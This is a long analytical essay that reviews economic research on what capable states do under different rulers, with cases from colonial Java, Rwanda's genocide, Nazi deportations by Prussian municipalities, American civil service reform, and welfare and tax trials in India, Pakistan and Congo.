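Dell and Olken (2018), in *The Development Effects Of The Extractive Colonial Economy*, studied the system's lasting effects by comparing the areas around the old sugar factories with other places where the Dutch could plausibly have built one. In *Colonial policies can result in economic growth*, a 2019 summary from the publisher, Dell reports that people near the old factories are now richer and better educated, and that their districts have more industry and public infrastructure. Dell and Olken also compared villages just inside and just outside the area that supplied each factory. The villages inside, which the Dutch forced to grow cane, had more schools, more village-owned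 land and higher levels of education, both historically and today.

The system was deadly while it lasted. *The Demographic Effects of Colonialism*, by De Zwart, Gallardo-Albarrán and Rijpma, tracks labour demands and death rates across Java from 1834 to 1879. Where the government demanded more labour, more people died, probably because workers were malnourished, plantations were unhygienic and infections spread among the people gathered there. In 1840, according to Wageningen University & Research, 30 more people died for every 1,000 workers called up.

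That pattern could mislead if officials demanded more labour from districts that were unhealthy for other reasons. De Zwart and colleagues therefore used world prices for coffee and sugar to predict labour demands. Higher prices gave the Dutch a reason to call up more workers, but prices did not depend on the health of any one Javanese district. The researchers estimate that Java's death rate by the late 1870s would have been roughly 10 to 30% higher if the government had not abolished the system.

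Both findings can be true, because the people who died were not the people who later went to the schools. Olken told MIT that the research does not argue that Dutch rule was a net good for people at the time. The research could not show that, because the comparison sites were also under Dutch rule. A village near a factory may have done better than other colonised villages even if colonisation harmed them all.

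Java also gives reason for caution about the evidence from Vietnam, because a survey taken a century later counts only the descendants of those who survived. Someone who looked only at modern incomes would judge the Cultivation System a success. As de Zwart and colleagues note on VoxEU, much of the research on colonial institutions has measured present-day outcomes, and less is known about the harm done at the time. The colonial government was competent at raising revenue for the Netherlands, but many of its subjects died as a result, and the later benefits were a by-product of factories the Dutch had built for themselves.

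### Rwanda

Rwanda allows a more direct test because its government changed its aims twice within a decade. Between 1700 and 1897, the Nyiginya kingdom spread from a small heartland to roughly the country's present borders. It had no writing or money and provided little except defence. It ruled through chiefs who, backed by the army, demanded food, labour and obedience. By the time the Germans colonised Rwanda, some villages had lived under the kingdom for almost two centuries and others for hardly any time.

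From 1990 to 1993 the Rwandan government fought an invading rebel army, the Rwandan Patriotic Front. In 1994 the government organised the genocide of the Tutsi minority, in which soldiers, militias and ordinary civilians killed between 500,000 and a million people in a hundred days. The rebels then won the war, and their new government fought the former militias until about 2000. In *The Origins of Violence in Rwanda*, Heldring (2021) reasoned that if the old kingdom had taught people to obey, the villages it had ruled longest should have been more peaceful when the government wanted peace and more violent when it ordered killing.

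Heldring measured violence in 1994 by the share of each village's population that local courts later prosecuted for organising the genocide, killing or trying to kill. The average share was 8%, and an extra century under the kingdom doubled it, adding about 8 percentage points. In an earlier version of the paper (Heldring 2019), he found that an extra century reduced the number of violent events by 37% in the years before and after the genocide. In the published article's summary, he claims this reduction only for the years before. The effect after 1994 was weaker, perhaps because the genocide had displaced about half the population.

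#### The distance from Nyanza

The kingdom may have chosen to conquer villages that were already orderly or prosperous, and such villages might have behaved differently in 1994 regardless of who had ruled them. Heldring therefore used distance from Nyanza, an early royal capital, to predict how long the kingdom had ruled each district. The kingdom grew by taking adjacent land, so places near Nyanza usually came under its rule first. He then related violence in 1994 to the predicted length of rule and ignored the rest of the variation, which might reflect the kingdom's choices.

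The method is sound only if distance from Nyanza affects modern violence through the kingdom's history alone. In its favour, archaeological finds and soil data suggest that the area around Nyanza was no more crowded or fertile than other areas before the kingdom arose. Nyanza is also no longer the centre of government, because the colonisers moved the capital to Kigali.

But Nyanza is in the south, where Tutsi were most numerous and most of the genocide took place. The rebels had invaded from Uganda in the north, where most of the fighting in other years occurred. Rwanda's geography could therefore explain both of Heldring's results even if the old kingdom had no lasting effect. Both results hold when he controls for the Tutsi share of the population, the province and the distances to Kigali and the national border. However, he has only 50 precolonial districts to help him separate the effect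 of history from that of location.

#### The coin-flipping experiment

In 2014 Heldring ran an experiment with 420 people near a river that had been the kingdom's border for most of the eighteenth century. Each participant sat alone in a room with thirty stacks of two 100-franc Rwandan coins. The total, 6,000 francs, was worth about a week's wages. For each stack, the participant flipped a separate coin. After tails they could keep both coins in the stack, but after heads they had to put one in an envelope as a tax for the government. Nobody else could see the flips, so anyone who paid too little could have attributed it to luck.

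If everyone had followed the rule, the average payment would have been 1,500 francs. People on the side that joined the kingdom later paid just under 70% of that, and people on the side that joined a century earlier paid about 9 percentage points more, or some 130 francs. Roughly one participant in ten had grown up across the river from where they now lived, and where people grew up seemed to matter more than where they lived. Heldring concludes that parents and communities pass obedience on, although this part of the evidence depends on only about 44 people.

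Honestly paying a small tax in private is very different from obeying an official's order to kill. In 1994 local officials summoned men to morning meetings, named the day's victims and fined anyone who missed a day of "work". The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed 209 imprisoned perpetrators, and 45% said they took part because of pressure from other Hutu or out of obedience, two motives that are hard to tell apart. The tax experiment makes it more plausible that habits of obedience differ between villages, but it can't show how much those habits contributed to the killing.

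Heldring found no link between how long the kingdom had ruled an area and the quality of its local government today, probably because the Belgians, who took over from the Germans, built a uniform administration across the country. But the public's readiness to comply lasted. In surveys, people in areas with a longer history of central rule were less tolerant of rule-breaking. They went to village meetings as often as other people but spoke up less. Women in these areas were also less likely to suffer violence from their partners, which a new constitution had outlawed in 2003, so obedience protected some people.

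This bears on the release hypothesis, because citizens willing to refuse an order constrain their rulers. The Nyiginya kingdom may have weakened that constraint, but other states have left different habits. Sara Lowes and colleagues used a similar game in 2017 with people descended from the Kuba kingdom, in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and found that they followed rules less than their neighbours did. Heldring suggests that the Kuba had laws and courts to enforce good behaviour and so relied less on social norms, whereas the Nyiginya kingdom had little besides norms. This explanation is reasonable, though he needed it only because the two results conflict. Along with the elected councils of Dai Viet, it suggests that how a state secures compliance matters more than how long it rules.

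### Germany

Rwanda shows how a state's effect on its citizens can outlast the state. In *The Cost of State-Building*, Heldring (2025) studies the administration itself, in Germany, and frames the study as a test of two views about what happens when bad rulers inherit a capable state. On the "optimistic" view, good officials restrain politicians. They will put less effort into work that goes against their organisation's purpose, and they should refuse illegal orders. On the "cautionary" view, common among anthropologists and historians, people have reason to resist building a strong state because they cannot know who will control it later. England delayed its first census from 1753 to 1801 partly because of such fears. Heldring traces the optimistic view to Weber, but Weber's remark that officials will carry on working for an occupying army fits the cautionary view better.

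From 1808, Prussia gave its towns wide powers to run their own affairs and raise taxes. In Bavaria, an edict of the same year forbade communities even to hire staff without approval, and Mecklenburg kept a largely feudal system of local government until the early twentieth century. Prussia unified Germany in 1871, but in the 1930s the formerly Prussian areas still had more effective local government than the others.

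In 1941 the Nazi government decided to deport all the Jews remaining in Germany. The Gestapo, its secret police, was in charge, and historians disagree about how much municipal governments contributed. Leipzig's records suggest that they could contribute a lot. In January 1942 the mayor met the heads of the police, finance and labour offices to prepare for a transport. The city supplied a school gymnasium as an assembly point and later used its trams to take people to another assembly point. Municipal officials went through the list of deportees, added names they thought were missing and removed people they believed to be dead. They knew where Jewish residents lived because their own departments had seized those residents' property and rehoused them.

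#### The border comparison

Heldring compared about 525 municipalities within 50 kilometres of Prussia's old outer border. After adjusting for the number of Jews living in each municipality in 1939, he found that the formerly Prussian ones deported 36% more people. That percentage is an approximation from a logarithmic scale. The exact figure is closer to 45%, or about 126 people instead of 88 for an otherwise average municipality.

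The two sides had similar Jewish populations before the war, similar emigration, similar votes for the Nazis and similar histories of medieval pogroms. The result holds for narrower and wider strips around the border, from 30 to 70 kilometres. Prussia might still have chosen to conquer unusual places, so Heldring repeated the comparison with only the territories it had gained by luck. Cleve, for example, became Prussian after its ruler died without a male heir in the seventeenth century. The result was much the same.

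Only about 19,000 Jews were left in Germany at the end of the war, so the less effective municipalities cannot have spared many people in total. Heldring finds that the gap opened early in the deportations, which means that formerly Prussian places carried out the policy sooner. Delay could save a life, as it did in 1938 when Gerry Levy of Magdeburg put off reporting for deportation to Buchenwald until the train had left, and the authorities released him three weeks later. But speed explains the timing of the deportations better than the final totals, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

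#### Comparing stops on the same train

To check whether the Gestapo had sent more or larger trains to formerly Prussian towns, Heldring matched individual deportees to more than 400 transports whose routes Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial centre, has reconstructed. He first followed each municipality month by month. Before a transport arrived, deportations followed similar trends in formerly Prussian municipalities and the others. In the month it arrived, formerly Prussian municipalities deported about 30% more people.

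He then compared different stops of the same train. If a train collected people in one town that had been Prussian and another that had not, the guards, route and orders from Berlin were the same at both, so any difference in how many people boarded, relative to how many Jews still lived there, must come from differences between the towns. Stops in former Prussia supplied about twice as many deportees. This comparison covers the whole country, including the large cities. When Heldring leaves out Berlin, the estimate falls to about the same level as at the border.

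These comparisons nearly rule out explanations based on the trains, but other local differences could still explain the results. For example, neighbours in some towns may have been quicker to denounce people than in others.

#### Taxes and services

The same municipalities were better at ordinary work. Among the larger towns with surviving records, formerly Prussian ones collected more tax per head, assisted more of their unemployed, and did better at building roads and collecting rubbish. The advantage was about the same before and after the Nazis took power. Their staffs were better paid and more specialised than those elsewhere, but no larger or better educated. These towns were also more likely to send up-to-date figures to the national statistical yearbook.

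No German municipality had organised mass deportations before, but they all kept lists of addresses and moved people around a city. Heldring calls this capacity fungible and thinks it transferred because the new tasks were so similar to the old ones. That similarity may also explain why capacity transferred so much better here than between the American farm and industry programmes of the 1930s. Population registers in occupied Europe were open to the same misuse.

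Capable local government still benefited most residents after 1933. But the Nuremberg Laws of 1935 stripped Jews of citizenship, so the state no longer counted them among the people it served. Their exclusion would barely affect average welfare, because Jews made up less than 1% of the population. A government that can decide who its citizens are can improve services for all of them while committing genocide against the people it excludes.

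#### Violence before 1933

Heldring finds no Prussian effect on anti-Semitic attacks before the Nazi takeover, when local governments had no systematic part in them. If people in former Prussia were simply more anti-Semitic, they should have attacked Jews more often even without the government's help. Newspapers and Jewish community publications recorded 744 anti-Semitic incidents between 1930 and the takeover. Most of the attackers were party thugs, who beat people, humiliated them in public and smashed their shops. Heldring's best estimate is 5% more incidents in former Prussia, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so a difference as large as the one in deportations is very unlikely.

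This supports his view that the difference lay in the local governments, but it fits poorly with the idea that capable governments simply do more of whatever they are told. Before 1933, official policy was to protect Jewish citizens and prosecute their attackers, so better local governments should have kept them safer. Kellogg Insight's *Is an Efficient Government Always a Good Thing?* (2022) reported this result from an earlier version of the research, in which formerly Prussian governments held attacks to zero. The 2025 version does not find it. Jewish residents presumably shared in the better roads and rubbish collection, but there is no sign that more capable local governments made them safer before 1933, and afterwards those governments became more dangerous to them.

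The votes offer some evidence on the release hypothesis. In 1933 the Nazis won almost the same share on both sides of the old border, so better local government doesn't seem to have made voters readier to support a party that would abolish elections. This comparison can't test whether a strong national state made it easier for the Nazis to consolidate power, because both sides had the same national government.

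### Conditions for abuse in Germany

Heldring looks for circumstances that made the Prussian effect larger or smaller. He splits the municipalities into two groups in four different ways and estimates the effect in each group.

He first divides municipalities where the Nazis were the largest party by their Nazi vote in 1933. The second division is by how committed the regional Nazi leaders were, which he judges from how many Jews their region had deported before deportation became national policy. The third is by hierarchy, which he measures as the ratio of white-collar to manual workers in the municipal government. Finally, he divides municipalities by how many of their white-collar staff were *Beamte*, officials who could hold their posts for life and whom he regards as especially committed to procedure. The table shows his estimates converted into exact percentages, with the 95% range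 in brackets.

| Division | Prussian effect in the high group | Prussian effect in the low group |
|---|---|---|
| Nazi vote | +32% (5 to 67) | +14% (−17 to 56) |
| Commitment of regional leaders | +68% (30 to 117) | +36% (6 to 76) |
| Hierarchy | +55% (13 to 112) | +30% (5 to 61) |
| Share of tenured officials | +80% (40 to 133) | +25% (−5 to 64) |

In each case the effect is larger in the high group, and Heldring concludes that it is concentrated there, but the ranges overlap a great deal. If the two groups in each row are treated as independent samples, none of the four differences is statistically significant at the usual level, and only the one for tenured officials comes close. Even where regional leaders were less committed or the administration was less hierarchical, formerly Prussian municipalities deported clearly more people than the others. Some of the measures are also crude.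 For example, a town that ran its own trams would employ many manual workers and so appear less hierarchical, regardless of how hierarchical its offices were.

#### What the Nazi vote measures

Heldring treats a high Nazi vote as a sign of weak electoral oversight, and takes the first row as evidence that democratic checks can prevent the abuse of state capacity. But the Nazis had abolished competitive elections years before the deportations began, so in 1941 voters could not remove a mayor in any municipality, whatever its earlier Nazi vote.

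The vote is a better measure of how many local people supported the Nazis. Heldring uses it that way in his main analysis, where the party's 1930 share stands for popular anti-Semitism. Where support was high, officials could expect more denunciations, more volunteers and less disapproval from their neighbours. He also finds that, across Germany as a whole, the Prussian effect was stronger in places with a history of medieval anti-Semitism, which he attributes to local collaborators.

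If oversight was what mattered, a country could protect its minorities by keeping its elections, but if it was popular support, elections might do little for a minority that most voters dislike. To tell the two readings apart, a researcher would need places with similar public opinion, only some of which could still vote their officials out, and Nazi Germany had no such places.

The better evidence that democratic constraints mattered is the timing. The same administrations existed before 1933, when elections, courts and a free press still operated, and they did not deport anybody. But those constraints ended when a government that wanted to persecute Jews took power, so we can't tell from the timing which change was decisive.

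#### Tenure and legality

In Germany the effect was largest where more officials had tenure. If this result holds up, it is a problem for the optimistic view, because secure posts are a central feature of Weberian bureaucracy and reformers often defend them as making officials freer to refuse orders. One reason for the result may be that towns granted tenure partly to reward commitment to the job. The Nazis had also passed a law in April 1933 to dismiss Jewish and politically unreliable civil servants, so tenure protected only the officials they were willing to keep.

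Some officials resisted. Friedrich Lehmann, who ran Frankfurt's finance department and had been an important figure in its Nazi administration, worked to have Jews taken off transports and hid a Jewish woman in his house in 1944. His position gave him information that the Gestapo lacked. A capable administration thus also gave individual officials the means to obstruct deportations, but across formerly Prussian municipalities this did not outweigh the administration's help in carrying them out.

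The Nazis took great care to make each act of repression legal within Germany before they carried it out. In Fukuyama's terms, Germany still had rule by law after it had lost the rule of law. Because officials' orders were legal, Germany doesn't test the optimistic claim that good officials will refuse illegal ones, and Heldring says it is unclear what they would have done if the orders had been illegal. A government that controls the legislature can change what is lawful, which limits how far officials, or AI systems in their place, can protect the public by refusing unlawful orders.

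### How typical these cases are

Researchers study Rwanda in 1994 and Germany in the 1940s because what happened there was so extreme, and few governments ever attempt anything similar. Dai Viet was unusual in a more benign way, since hardly any other state of its time required villages to elect their councils. Researchers also don't know whether states with accidental, well-documented borders resemble other states.

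Each study also compares places within one country, so none can show what would have happened if the whole country had been less capable. The Gestapo could rely on local officials in most of Germany. If none of them had been useful, it might have sent more of its own men or deported far fewer people, and comparing two groups of towns cannot show which.

Deciding whether to strengthen a state today requires knowing how likely it is to come under a government like Germany's in 1933. Heldring estimates how much harm a capable administration adds under such a government, but the probability of one taking power can't be estimated from a single country's history. The benefits are also hard to compare with the harm, because better roads and higher tax receipts do not convert easily into lives. His evidence therefore justifies treating future abuse as a real risk of state building, but it does not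 show that the harm usually exceeds the benefits.

Heldring told Kellogg Insight that his result is "not universally translatable", because strong legal frameworks and political competition can counter bad orders. He cited officials in Georgia and elsewhere who refused to help a sitting American president overturn an election. They behaved as the optimistic view predicts, but courts and voters supported them, and the request was illegal.

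## Civil service reforms and field experiments

Few agencies change their task as completely as the German municipalities did in 1941. Most go on doing the same work, such as delivering letters or paying pensions, and the everyday question is what the public gains when they get better at it. Researchers can study this more directly than they can study old borders, because some reforms reached certain cities years before others and some can be tested in randomised trials. In such a trial, a lottery decides which places get a new system first, so the places with and without it should otherwise be alike.

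### The Pendleton Act

For much of the nineteenth century, the party that won the American presidency gave federal jobs to its supporters, who paid part of their salaries to the party and worked in its campaigns. In 1881 a disappointed office-seeker assassinated President James Garfield, and two years later Congress passed the Pendleton Act. The act required competitive examinations for some federal jobs, protected the people who held them from being fired for political reasons, and banned compulsory payments to parties.

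The Act first covered only 14,000 of 133,000 federal employees, according to figures that Government Executive (2022) takes from a biography of Theodore Roosevelt, and the number of patronage jobs kept rising until 1901. Because of this slow start, reformed and unreformed offices did the same work side by side for years, which helps researchers compare them.

The new rules reached post offices in 23 large cities in 1883 and 556 smaller ones in 1893. Aneja and Xu (2024), in *Strengthening State Capacity*, compared these cities with others the reform had not yet reached, counting how often each post office sent mail to the wrong place. Clerks on the mail trains, who belonged to a separate branch of the service, recorded these errors, so a post office could not hide its own.

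Errors fell by 15 to 20% in the reformed cities. This result depends mainly on the smaller cities reformed in 1893, because the estimate for the first group of 23 cities alone is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. In those first 23, each carrier handled 8 to 10% more mail, and the cost per item fell by 10 to 12%.

Aneja and Xu find little sign that examinations brought in the better people reformers had expected. New staff resembled the old in age, literacy and origin, and five years after the reform about half of the workers in a typical reformed office were still patronage appointees. The main change was in turnover. In an average year 18% of postal workers left, and the reform cut that by about a quarter. Nearly all of the reduction came in presidential election years, when a new administration would otherwise have replaced experienced staff with its own supporters.

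The performance gains were also concentrated in election years. The error rate fell almost six times as much in those years as in other years, when the fall was too small to distinguish from zero. The improvements in mail per carrier and in cost were at least twice as large in election years. The reform thus helped the public mostly by preventing a disruption that politicians had caused every four years.

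The reform may also have weakened the parties. The number of partisan newspapers, which local parties often financed, fell by about 9% in reformed cities. This evidence is weak because the data include only one election before the reform and show no clear change in the papers' share of circulation. If the parties did weaken, the Post Office became more competent while the people who had controlled it lost power, because the reform worked by taking a political tool away from them.

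#### The customs service

The same Act did much less for the customs service, which collected more than half of federal revenue. *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance* (Moreira and Pérez, 2024) compares customs districts with at least 50 employees in 1883, which had to hold exams, with smaller districts, which did not.

The examinations changed the staff much as reformers had hoped. New recruits to posts that required an exam were 9 percentage points more likely to have previously held a professional occupation and 11 points less likely to have held an unskilled one. Two-year turnover fell by 27%. Yet Moreira and Pérez find no clear change in the districts' spending, revenue collected or revenue per dollar spent, even after twenty years.

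One reason is that the Act exempted posts below a certain salary. Politicians who could no longer fill the better jobs created more of the poorly paid ones, and the share of staff in such posts nearly doubled. Politicians also still chose each district's head, the collector of customs, and Moreira and Pérez find that revenue depended partly on who held that post. In the Post Office, by contrast, the rules covered every clerk and carrier in a reformed city.

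The two results conflict less than they seem to. Only eleven customs districts had to hold examinations, so the customs estimate is imprecise. Aneja and Xu point out that its margin of error includes an improvement as large as the one they found in the Post Office. Revenue per dollar also omits things importers would have noticed, such as how quickly goods cleared the port. And more customs revenue wasn't necessarily good for Americans, because higher duties reduce trade and raise prices.

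Later reforms of this kind have had mixed results too. An independent agency rated only 42% of a set of 71 World Bank-funded reforms successful (Moreira and Pérez 2022, *Civil Service Reform and Organizational Practices*).

### Patronage at the top

Letter carriers do routine work, so the public has little reason to want politicians to choose them. The case for political control is stronger for senior officials, who make decisions that elections are supposed to influence. Xu told the American Economic Association, in *Building better bureaucracy* (2024), that it "seems crazy" that a president could not hire and fire, but that presidents can abuse this power for private political gain.

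Xu (2018), in *The Costs of Patronage*, tested whether loyalty makes senior officials perform better, using the governors of British colonies between 1854 and 1966. Until 1930, the minister in London appointed governors as he pleased. Xu used family trees, aristocratic titles and schools to identify governors with social ties to the minister of the day. Governors usually served six years, and ministers often changed during a term, so Xu could compare the same man's performance in the same colony when he had ties to the minister and when he didn't.

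Connected governors received posts that paid 10% more. They raised 4% less revenue while their friend was in office, mainly because they granted more tax exemptions to the settler elite, and they invested less in public works. Both gaps disappeared after 1930, when a reform gave an independent board a say in appointments (Xu, *The costs of public sector patronage*, Microeconomic Insights). A later paper, *The colonial origins of fiscal capacity* (Xu 2019), found that countries that had more of these patronage governors are weaker at raising taxes today.

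Patronage therefore served governors and settlers at the expense of the colonial treasury. It is less certain that the colonised population also lost. They would presumably have benefited somewhat from the roads and harbours that were not built, but a colonial government could also spend its money on controlling them, and Java under the Dutch shows that a colony's revenue does not necessarily benefit its people. Xu measured taxes and investment and has no data on living conditions.

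In January 2025, President Donald Trump revived a plan to remove protection against dismissal from federal officials whose work influences policy. The government estimated that this would affect about 50,000 posts. Supporters argue that protected officials can obstruct an elected government, and some evidence suggests that political disagreement affects their work. Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Xu matched American procurement officers to voter registrations and found in 2023 that cost overruns on contracts were about 8% larger when the officer in charge belonged to the party opposed to the president.

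Replacing those officials also does harm. In Brazil, where a new mayor can replace many school staff, Mitra Akhtari, Diana Moreira and Laura Trucco found in 2022 that pupils' test scores fell by 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations after a change of party. The loss per child is small, but it affects every child in the municipal schools. Neither study covers whether protected officials are more likely to refuse improper orders, which may matter most. The German evidence gives little reason to think so, since the Prussian effect on deportations appeared largest where more officials had tenure.

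### Hospital managers

Hospitals are the best-studied case outside government administration, and patient survival is a direct measure of welfare. In *Managers and Public Hospital Performance* (2025), Pablo Muñoz and Cristóbal Otero studied a reform in Chile that introduced competitive recruitment and higher pay for public hospital directors. Deaths in hospital fell by about 8%, and a change in the mix of patients does not explain the fall. The reform mainly replaced doctors who had no management training with people who had studied management. Selection mattered more here than in the American post offices, where it hardly mattered, perhaps because a hospital director has far more influence than a letter carrier.

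Other evidence supports the same conclusion but is weaker on causation. Nicholas Bloom, Carol Propper, Stephan Seiler and John Van Reenen interviewed managers and senior staff at 100 English public hospitals about how they tracked performance, set targets and dealt with poor staff. Hospitals with better practices had fewer deaths after heart attacks. K. John McConnell and colleagues found a similar pattern in 597 American cardiac units. Because good hospitals may attract good managers, Bloom and colleagues also used differences in competition that arose for political reasons. Governments avoid closing hospitals in closely contested constituencies, which leaves more rival hospitals in those areas. Hospitals with more rivals were better managed, and more of their heart-attack patients survived. Competition may also have saved lives in other ways, such as making hospitals buy better equipment,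 so the higher survival cannot all be attributed to management.

Organizations can also report using a management practice without really carrying it out. In 2009 researchers reported that a surgical checklist, which has the team confirm details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation, had cut the death rate after surgery from 1.5% to 0.8% in eight hospitals around the world. Ontario then required its hospitals to report publicly whether they used one. Nearly all said they did, but across 101 hospitals the death rate only went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Ontario's rate was already low, so there was less room to improve, and some surgical teams may have ticked the boxes without making the checks.

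Managers can also be effective at pursuing the wrong goals. A public inquiry led by the lawyer Robert Francis concluded in 2013 that the board of Stafford Hospital in England had concentrated on finances, national targets and gaining greater independence while patients suffered appalling neglect. The hospital gained that independence in 2008. Patients would have been better served by managers who were less effective at pursuing those aims and gave the wards more attention.

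### Two identity checks in India

Two large trials of similar technology by the same three economists also differed in their choice of target. Both concerned fraud in Indian welfare programmes, where officials and dealers were keeping money or food meant for the poor.

#### Payment cards in Andhra Pradesh

India's rural employment scheme guarantees each rural household 100 days of paid work a year. Local officials report who has worked, and some claim wages for work nobody did. The state of Andhra Pradesh introduced Smartcards, which link each worker or pensioner to a bank account and a fingerprint, and hired local staff to pay people in their own villages. For *Building State Capacity* (2016), Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar persuaded the government to use a lottery to set the order in which 157 subdistricts, with 19 million people, received the system.

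Two years later, only about half of the payments in the chosen subdistricts went through the new system. The estimates cover everyone in those subdistricts, including people the system had not reached, so they show what a government can expect from a real, incomplete rollout.

Workers spent 22 fewer minutes collecting each payment, a fifth less than before, and received their wages 6 to 10 days sooner. Households earned 24% more from the employment scheme, although the government spent no more on it, because less money went missing before it reached them. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that this leakage fell by 41% in the employment scheme and by 47% in pensions. Officials could no longer list fake workers and seem to have offered more real work, and the share of households that found work on the scheme rose from 42% to 49%.

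The faster payments and the lower leakage had different causes. Payments came faster throughout the villages that switched to the new system, even for people without cards, which suggests that the new payment organisation was responsible. Leakage fell only among people who had cards.

These gains came at the expense of officials who had been stealing rather than the poorest households. Households in the Smartcard areas did at least as well as households at the same earnings rank elsewhere, from the lowest earners to the highest. Some individuals could still have lost while others gained, which this comparison would not detect. But more than 90% of people who had used the new system preferred it to the old one, and the time it saved workers was alone worth more than the system cost the government to run.

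#### Food rations in Jharkhand

In Jharkhand, poor households buy subsidised grain from licensed dealers. From 2016 the state required customers to prove their identity with a fingerprint linked to Aadhaar, India's national biometric identity number. The economists again used a lottery to decide which areas went first, this time among 132 subdistricts with about 15 million beneficiaries. They reported in 2020 that the requirement by itself did not reduce leakage. It made buying the grain slightly more costly for the average household and cut benefits by about 10% for households that had not registered an Aadhaar number.

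In *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs* (2022), Muralidharan and colleagues distinguish identity fraud from quantity fraud, in which a dealer gives customers less grain than they are due. Checking fingerprints confirms who the customer is but doesn't prevent quantity fraud. Smartcards worked in Andhra Pradesh partly because much of the theft there used the names of people who had not worked. Jharkhand adopted biometric authentication even though identity fraud was not its main problem.

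In 2017 the state began using the scanners' records to calculate how much grain each dealer should have left, and cut the next delivery by that amount. Leakage fell sharply, but dealers who no longer had the grain passed part of the shortage on to their customers. The state also cancelled ration cards that it believed belonged to invented households. According to The Wire, the economists' survey found that close to 88% of the cancelled cards belonged to real households. An official with a target for cancellations would count all of them as successes, including those that took ration cards away from real households.

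*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2025) estimates that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point during the reforms. The press reported starvation deaths in families that had lost their rations because they could not link an Aadhaar number.

Muralidharan and colleagues described the results as a trade-off between corruption and exclusion. Drèze and colleagues replied in *Balancing corruption and exclusion* that this was misleading, because the fingerprint requirement had brought "pain without gain" and the cuts to dealers' deliveries had lasted only briefly. The two sides disagree less about the data than about what to count as the reform. If the reform is the fingerprint requirement alone, the trial supports the critics, because the requirement excluded people without reducing theft, which is not a trade-off. The later cuts did reduce theft,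 but a few months of savings hardly justify the harm.

#### Who kept the savings

| | Andhra Pradesh | Jharkhand |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | Wages and pensions | Subsidised food |
| Main aim | Paying the right people on time | Cutting leakage |
| If the fingerprint check failed | Paper fingerprints, or a trusted official could vouch for the person | A code sent by phone, which few people could use |
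| Who gained from lower leakage | Workers and pensioners | The state's budget |
| Effect on access | More households found work | 1.5 to 2 million people lost benefits at some point |

Both states became better at verifying identity. Andhra Pradesh left its total spending unchanged, so the money officials could no longer steal went to workers and pensioners. Jharkhand used better information to send out less grain. Mistaken payments there counted as failures, while mistaken refusals looked like savings, as also happened with automated benefit checks in Australia and the Netherlands.

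The states differed in wealth and in the kind of fraud they faced, and one paid cash through banks while the other relied on shopkeepers, so the comparison between them is not itself an experiment. But the card cancellations and reduced deliveries were choices about how to use the information, and a richer state could have made them too. Muralidharan and colleagues now advise governments to put beneficiaries' experience ahead of savings, to keep methods that work when the scanner or connection fails, and to survey people continually to catch exclusion early.

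### Tax collectors in Punjab and Kananga

Rewarding officials for results is a common way to improve an agency. In *State effectiveness*, Bandiera, Callen and colleagues (2024) consider the evidence clear that incentives affect officials' performance, but think researchers know much less about how to build a whole bureaucracy that works. A trial in Punjab, Pakistan, shows why strong incentives may still do little for the public.

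In *Tax Farming Redux* (2015), Khan, Khwaja and Olken randomly assigned 482 property tax units to ordinary pay or one of three bonus schemes. The first scheme rewarded only revenue. The second, according to the International Growth Centre, also rewarded accurate assessments and taxpayer satisfaction, and the third paid a more flexible bonus at the end of the year. After two years, units with any bonus collected about 10% more than those on ordinary pay, and units with the revenue-only bonus collected about 14% more.

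Most of the extra money came from a small number of properties that collectors began to tax at their true value. Most owners paid no more tax but reported paying higher bribes. To see why, suppose a house should pay 10,000 rupees in tax, but the collector records only 4,000 in return for a bribe. On ordinary pay, he loses nothing by leaving the record alone, so a small bribe is enough. If he earns a 30% bonus on extra revenue, correcting the record would bring him 1,800 rupees, so he will want at least that much to leave it alone. The owner still saves money by paying any bribe below 6,000, so the two can agree on a larger bribe and leave the record unchanged.

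The province became better at raising revenue, its collectors became richer, and most taxpayers were worse off or no better off unless the government spent the extra money on something they valued. Khan and colleagues found that taxpayers were not much less satisfied under the revenue-only bonus than under the others, so adding satisfaction to the target did little to protect them.

Taxation can also give people a reason to watch the government. In 2016 the provincial government in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, sent collectors door to door in some neighbourhoods for the first time to collect a property tax. Weigel wrote for the World Bank that the tax was about $2 per household, a typical day's income. People in the other neighbourhoods were supposed to pay at a bank, and almost nobody did.

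*The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel 2020) describes the tax campaign, which reached randomly chosen neighbourhoods among the 356 in the study. The campaign raised the share of owners who paid from 0.1% to 11.6%, and the share of residents who attended a town hall meeting or submitted an evaluation of the government from roughly 16% to 21%. Taking part cost the average person about a day's household income, so politeness to an interviewer alone doesn't explain the increase. Weigel also reports that residents of taxed neighbourhoods came to believe that the government had more revenue, wasted less of it and owed them more services.

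This is evidence against the release hypothesis, at least for a state this weak. The government gained some power to tax, and its citizens responded by demanding more from it, as Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of the corridor predicts. But the government hosted the meetings and collected the evaluations, and attending a meeting gives citizens much less power than being able to remove a governor. People may also lose interest once a tax is no longer new, according to a summary for the International Centre for Tax and Development (ICTD).

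*Local Elites as State Capacity*, by Balan, Bergeron and colleagues, compared state collectors with neighbourhood chiefs in a later trial covering 45,162 properties in the city. The chiefs raised 43% more revenue, probably because they knew who could afford to pay. But as in Punjab, the more effective collectors were also better placed to take bribes, and the chiefs took more than the state collectors did.

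### When rulers change the task

A randomised trial measures the effect of a new system by comparing places with and without it. The comparison does not show the effect of anything that both groups share, including the government's aims. In Andhra Pradesh, the state government wanted to pay workers in all 157 subdistricts, so the trial measured the effect of Smartcards under a government with that aim. If a later government decided to deny work to a religious minority, the subdistricts with fingerprint records might do this more thoroughly, and the trial's results would not have predicted how much harm followed.

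Researchers also need a government's permission to run a trial, and the governments that grant it are willing to let outsiders measure their work and publish failures. A regime that wanted a population register to find its opponents would be unlikely to invite economists to run a randomised trial of it. Trials therefore over-represent governments whose aims are at least tolerable, and their average results are probably better than if the same tools were given to governments in general.

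Jharkhand comes closest to an exception, because the state changed how it used the scanners while the economists were still studying them. Within about a year, the state, which had used them to check customers, was using them to reduce deliveries. It was still running a food programme, so the change was very small compared with the one in Germany, but it turned a minor inconvenience for most people into a loss of food for many.

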